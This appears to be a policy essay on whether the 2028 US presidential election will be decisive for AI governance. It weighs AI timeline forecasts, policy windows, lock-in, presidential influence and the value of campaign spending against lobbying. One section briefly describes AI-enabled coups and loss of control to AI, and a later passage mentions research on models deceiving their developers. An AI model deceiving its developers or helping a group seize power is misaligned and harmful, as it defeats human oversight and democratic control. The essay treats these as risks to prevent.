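A promise to act by April 2029 will achieve little if companies and governments make the important decisions about AI before then. Herd expects many of those decisions to come after that date. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* makes the fullest case for treating this election as decisive, though parts of the argument are older. The March 2025 forum post that urged advocates to practise on the midterms also said that either the 2024 or the 2028 election was probably the most important in human history. The online essay proposing Dustin Moskovitz said 2028 might be one of the last elections that could shape AI governance in the long run.

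The whole argument needs five premises:

1. The critical decisions about AI will fall between January 2029 and January 2033.
2. The president will have real influence over them.
3. The people who might win would decide differently.
4. The results will be hard to reverse.
5. Advocates can affect who wins, or what the winner does.

Critical decisions include whether companies may let AI systems design their own successors and whether the US offers China a deal on limits. The argument fails if any premise is false, and it is weak if several are doubtful. Herd spends most of his post on the president's influence and on whether voters will come to care. He says almost nothing about whether the following president could undo what the winner does, although the election would hardly be decisive if so.

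### When will the decisions come?

Herd bases his timing on what he calls the most careful predictions, citing *AI 2040* as his example. *AI 2040: Plan A* is an essay from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It calls for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in their summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo that he describes the plan as a proposal, not a prediction. His group also publishes forecasts, but some of them support Herd's argument less well than he implies.

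Those forecasts are mainly about an "automated coder", which the group defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, before the election. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The AI Futures Project reported in August that its estimates had shortened slightly again.

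Kokotajlo's simplest method shows how fragile these dates are. He estimated in August 2026 that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that AI could replace them all once the speed-up reached about twenty times. He subtracts one from each figure, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes that what remains doubles every five months:

> months to wait = doubling time × log₂ [(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

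If the doubling time is five months, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028, 21 months after August 2026. If it is eight months, the coder would arrive in June 2029, a few months into the next presidency. For the coder to arrive before that presidency begins, the doubling time must be just under seven months or shorter, and nobody can measure it that precisely. The date also depends on the starting speed-up. Anthropic employees reported an average fourfold speed-up in an April survey, while METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found only 1.04 to 1.2 times and thought its own figure too low. With a starting speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest believable value, and the same five-month doubling time, the coder would arrive in spring 2030.

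Other forecasters ask about different milestones. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges and assemble a model car. For most of 2025 the median answer was in the early 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of specialists about slower and faster scenarios. In results published in November 2025, the average panellist expected 23% of the panel to say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled the "rapid" scenario, in which AI outdoes human software engineers and compresses years of research into weeks. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined answers gave machines a 10%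 chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Who would be president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder (median) | Mid-2028 | Trump |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder (median) | Mid-2030 | Winner in 2028 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | First general AI system (median) | Early 2030s | Winner in 2028 or 2032 |
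| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task (50% chance) | 2047 | Winner in 2044 |

Brendan Halstead, the August update's third author, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The chance that it arrives during the next presidential term depends on how he would divide the first 60 points between the periods before and after the January 2029 inauguration. If 30 points fall before the inauguration and 30 in the year after it, and the next 20 are spread evenly over five years, another 12 fall before January 2033, for a total of 42%. If 45 of the first 60 points fall before the inauguration, the total drops to 27%. So even a forecaster who expects an automated coder soon may think it will more likely than not arrive outside the term.

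If Kokotajlo's median is right, the automated coder will arrive under Trump and the Congress of 2027–28. Advocates would then need to persuade the AI companies, a president who calls AI fears a hoax, and a Congress whose bills he can veto. The winner of the 2028 election would inherit whatever arrangements resulted. But AGI, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, may be a more important milestone. The project's forecasters disagree about how long it would take to reach AGI after coding is automated, and Halstead's simulations range from months to many years. Even if the automated coder arrives in May 2028, the hardest decisions could still fall to the president who takes office eight months later.

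If the researchers Grace surveyed are closer to right, the United States will hold four more presidential elections after 2028 before machines can do everything. The 2028 election would then matter mostly because of what the winner started.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. But if advocates win a slowdown of a year or two in 2027, they might move the critical decisions from Trump's term into the next, which would make the 2028 election more important.

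These forecasts have a fair record so far. The group estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It says its biggest error was expecting AI to become a much bigger issue for voters by now. The survey it used to measure this showed no increase. Herd's strategy depends on public alarm rising as AI improves, so this error matters more to it than a wrong forecast of a benchmark score would.

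### Windows that open and close

Candidates and campaigners call nearly every presidential election the most important of our lifetimes. Historians would agree that 1860 was decisive, and perhaps one or two others, out of the 60 the United States has held. Someone who knew nothing about 2028 should therefore start with a probability of a few per cent that it will be decisive. Advocates can reasonably argue for a higher figure, since no earlier president had to decide what to do about machines that might outthink people. But the March 2025 post does not settle whether the decisive election is 2028 or the one just past, which suggests that people use the word loosely.

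The political scientist John Kingdon offered a more careful way to think about timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in health and transport policy over several years and concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop more or less separately. Problems come to officials' attention, often through a disaster. Specialists work on proposals, which may go unused for years. Political conditions change, for instance when a new president takes office. A policy window is a limited period when all three come together and a change that is usually blocked becomes possible, but someone has to be ready to connect them. Windows close quickly. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, or they may fail once and move on, or the people who cared may leave.

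In one of Kingdon's cases, supporters of public transport kept the same proposal ready through several policy windows. They presented it first as an answer to traffic jams, then to air pollution, and then to the energy shortage.

The drawer was empty in June 2026, when officials wanted to restrict Fable and had to make do with an export-control letter.

A presidential inauguration creates an opportunity for policy change on a known date, which is the best argument for preparing for 2029. That opportunity is shorter than the presidential term, because presidents usually have the most influence over Congress in their first year, and by mid-2030 members would be campaigning for the midterms. An opportunity could also come earlier, because a serious AI accident would create one under any president. A bill drafted in 2027 would be useful in both cases, but a good relationship with one candidate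 might not help in either.

### What could a president lock in?

Policy windows matter more when the choices made in them last. Path dependence means that early steps make it harder to change direction later. Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds out of three, and the expected final share of red is two-thirds. If the first ball is black, it is one-third. Later draws follow the same rule but have less effect, because they build on the earlier ones. By the time the urn holds 100 balls, one more draw changes the expected final share by only about one percentage point.

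Some early technology policies have lasted in this way. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, when few Americans were online. It shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Both Trump and Joe Biden called for its repeal in 2020, but it is still law because large companies and millions of users had come to depend on it. A 2029 law shielding AI developers from lawsuits could become as hard to remove, as could a licensing agency once companies had organised themselves around its rules.

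Treaties can lock in countries' status as of a particular date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. An AI agreement that capped computing power at current levels would similarly favour whoever was ahead when it was signed, which is one reason China might refuse to sign while it was behind.

The structure of the AI market could become hard to change even without a law. If AI does much of the work of improving AI, a company with a six-month lead may pull further ahead, and five competing firms might become one while a president waits two years to intervene. Plan A calls for spreading power across more companies and countries while the leading ones slow down, which would be easier before one company dominates.

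The worst kind of lock-in is a small group taking control of a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader whose army and civil service consisted largely of obedient AI systems would not need human cooperation, and later elections might not be free. Losing control to AI itself would also be permanent if it went far enough.

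But people often mistake old policies for permanent ones. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. The big airlines had built their businesses around these rules and mostly wanted to keep them. Congress voted to deregulate the industry in 1978 anyway, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Ordinary AI rules made from 2029 would probably also last for a while and then be open to change. The fourth premise is much stronger for a coup or a loss of control than for anything a president is likely to sign.

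### Does it matter who wins?

Five political scientists were studying lobbying in Washington when George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton, so they could see how a change of president affected ordinary policy. They followed 98 issues chosen between 1999 and 2002, and the 2000 election changed the direction of 17 of them. Some bills that Clinton had vetoed went ahead, and Bush and the Republican Congress repealed workplace injury rules that the outgoing administration had just issued. The election affected 43% of the issues that strongly divided the parties, 14% of those that divided them somewhat, and hardly any of the rest.

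AI is starting to divide the parties, which suggests that the winner in 2028 will matter quite a lot. By the same reasoning, if advocates succeed in keeping AI safety bipartisan, the presidential election will matter less for their cause. That would be a good outcome for them, but they can't argue both that AI safety is bipartisan and that the election is decisive for it.

Herd's argument has a similar difficulty. He thinks the next administration probably won't treat AI as this one does, because job losses, hacking and fears within the security services will push it to act. He compares the present to January 2020, when governments were doing little about COVID-19 but would soon do a great deal. If he is right that events will force the government to act, a president who had never thought about AI might do much the same as one whom advocates had spent years cultivating. Trump's reversal after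 Mythos also suggests this.

Evidence on whether individual leaders matter is mixed. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) examines national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths is close to random. It finds that economic growth tended to change after the death of an autocrat, but finds no clear effect in democracies. However, a president has less control over growth than over a military or diplomatic crisis. In October 1962, most of John F. Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade. Some decisions about AI may also be made by a few people with poor information and very little time, and the president would still choose how to respond even if events forced a response.

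Many critical decisions will never reach the president. Companies choose what to train, and can use a model internally for months before outsiders know what it can do. State legislatures have written most of the existing AI safety law, and judges will decide how much of it survives. China will decide whether to match an American slowdown. Herd is somewhat reassured that Xi Jinping's keynote at the 2026 World AI Conference called for measures to "forestall loss of control", but recognises that Xi may also mean that the Communist Party should not lose control of people who have powerful AI. A president can influence all of these decision-makers, but advocates who attribute every AI decision during the term to the president will overestimate the election's importance.

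### Could stronger control make things worse?

A president who can shut down a dangerous model can also shut down a critic's model, or take the best one for the government's own use. Herd accepts that this worry is valid, but he thinks it is wishful to hope the government "just won't notice AI potential", so voters should choose someone trustworthy. He expects presidents to take charge of AI projects much as they would a new superweapon, with Congress approving it afterwards, if at all.

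This answer changes what advocates should look for in a candidate. In a reply to a commenter, Herd says his most important criterion is that the candidate not be a sociopath or a sadist, because such a person in command of superintelligence could produce a future worse than extinction. Someone who agreed with him might prefer a decent candidate with no AI policy to a ruthless one who promised inspections, but most advocates' questionnaires wouldn't reveal that difference in character.

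Herd's answer also covers only one election. The powers a careful president gains after 2029 will pass to the winner in 2032, who may be nothing like the first. Temporary powers with court review, which the Center for American Progress has proposed, would reduce that danger but would also slow down a good president in an emergency. People who fear loss of control more than a coup will accept fewer limits than those who fear a coup more, and I don't think any poll or precedent could settle who is right.

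### What is the effort worth?

Suppose advocates spend $50 million on the 2028 election. The expected benefit is the product of five numbers, one for each premise, each estimated assuming the earlier premises hold. All the numbers here are invented.

We assume a 40% chance that the critical decisions fall in the term and a 50% chance that the president has real influence over them. We also assume that a better White House policy would make those decisions 30 percentage points more likely to go well, that the results have a 50% chance of lasting, and that the $50 million has a 2% chance of changing who wins or what the winner does.

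> 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0006

The campaign would therefore have a 6 in 10,000 chance of making AI turn out well when it would otherwise have turned out badly. The next table varies one number at a time, holding the others fixed.

| Factor | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess | Chances in 10,000, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions fall in the term | 20% | 40% | 60% | 3 to 9 |
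| President has real influence | 30% | 50% | 80% | 3.6 to 9.6 |
| Difference a better policy makes | 10 points | 30 points | 50 points | 2 to 10 |
| Results last | 25% | 50% | 90% | 3 to 10.8 |
| Advocates change the result or the policy | 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 0.3 to 15 |

Halving any factor halves the answer, but we know less about some factors than others. Each of the first four ranges changes the answer by a factor of about three to five, while the last changes it by a factor of 50. A donor deciding what to do about 2028 would therefore learn more from good evidence on whether campaigns like this work than from advocates' extensive debate about when transformative AI will arrive.

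Even 2% may be too high. Public First spent $15 million without winning Alex Bores a House primary, and Tom Steyer spent $300 million without winning a single delegate in 2020. Most of the 2% would have to come from changing what a winner does, such as by supplying a policy adviser or getting a promise the candidate would not have made anyway. The last factor can also be negative. A third-party campaign might elect the worse nominee, or large donations from AI donors might make a sympathetic candidate look bought. If the campaign has a 3% chance of helping and a 1% chance of doing equal harm, the net figure is 2%. If those chances were reversed, the campaign would do more harm than good on average.

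The factors also affect one another. If a serious AI accident happened in early 2028, AI would become the main subject of the campaign and every candidate would promise to act. The difference between the candidates might then fall from 30 points to 10, while advocates' chance of influencing the winner might double to 4%. The answer would fall from six in 10,000 to four, making advocates' spending less valuable.

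People who worry about extinction may feel that even a tiny chance of preventing it is worth almost any price. But stakes that large can make almost any project look worthwhile, including the other things AI safety advocates could do with the money. Suppose, more modestly, that one in 100 bad sets of decisions leads to a disaster that kills all 340 million Americans. The campaign would then save about 2,040 lives on average, at roughly $24,500 each. That looks like a bargain next to the more than $13 million at which the Department of Transportation values preventing a single death in assessing safety rules. But the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that some malaria charities save a life for around $5,000, and the evidence for malaria nets is far better than anything in the table above. If one in ten bad sets of decisions led to such a disaster, the campaign would cost about $2,450 per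 life saved, roughly half GiveWell's figure.

### Lobbying, state law and research

A commenter on Herd's post argues that working to elect a good leader in two years is "strictly worse" than political action now, such as resisting data centres and surveillance or lobbying to make developers liable for harm. Herd agrees about surveillance, but he doubts that moving data centres elsewhere would help. He also worries that liability would prevent small accidents that might otherwise alarm the public into supporting a slowdown. The commenter compares this to driving without a seatbelt so that minor crashes will teach you to be careful. Herd replies that it depends on whether current methods for making AI safe will keep working as AI improves, which he says he doesn't know. Either way, hoping for useful accidents seems a poor basis for policy, since nobody can control how severe they will be.

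Federal lobbying favours whoever wants to keep the law unchanged. Amy McKay's *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012) estimates that it takes 3.5 lobbyists supporting a proposal to offset one opposing it. At that ratio, advocates of an AI licensing bill would need 350 lobbyists to offset 100 from AI companies. Her data are old and cover many kinds of policy, so the exact ratio may not hold for AI. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes a similar imbalance in lobbying on the 2009 climate bill, where firms that expected to lose money from the bill lobbied significantly more effectively than firms that expected to gain.

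Lobbying can still work. The five political scientists who studied the 98 issues found that policy had changed on about 40% of them within four years. Headlines at the time said that most lobbying achieves nothing, while the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, called 40% an astonishing success rate. The figure doesn't show how often lobbying caused the change. An economist estimated that lobbying has a very small effect on energy bills. A group would have to spend at least $3 million to raise a bill's chance of becoming law by 1.2 percentage points, even if nobody lobbied against it.

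At that rate, $50 million would buy about 20 points, but each extra million surely buys less, and the AI industry would fight back. If the money raised the chance of a federal testing law by two points, and the law made critical decisions five points more likely to go well, lobbying would add ten chances in 10,000 of a good outcome, compared with six for the election. If the money bought only one point, lobbying would add five. Nobody knows which is better, and the commenter goes much too far in saying "strictly worse".

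McKay's ratio favours advocates when they defend existing law, such as the states' AI laws against a federal override. Defending those laws is therefore one of the easier things advocates can do in 2027, along with passing new ones in states where the governor is willing. A new federal law has to overcome both the opposition's advantage and, until January 2029, Trump's veto, and an election is one of the few things that can break that kind of deadlock. In one example from the study of the 98 issues, Clinton vetoed the repeal of the estate tax in 2000, and Bush signed a law phasing it out the following year.

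Some useful work doesn't depend on who wins. Technical research into whether a model is deceiving its developers would help any president who wanted to test models, and would help the companies if no president did. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, recommends that the US use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Officials could start on verification under Trump, which would save a year or two for a successor who wanted a treaty. IFP also notes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" AI research done by AI. Advocates can also address Congress without waiting for a sympathetic president. According to the AI Futures Project's website, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

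Advocates don't have to choose between these options all at once. Drafting bills, training possible appointees and briefing contenders costs little, needs to happen in 2027, and would be useful to Congress even if every favoured candidate lost. A large advertising budget can wait until that autumn, when the field of candidates and the pace of AI progress will both be clearer. If Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is right, AI should be making engineers about eight times as fast by October 2027. If the doubling time is really ten months, the speed-up will be under four times, and donors will have more reason to think the next president will still have decisions to make about AI.
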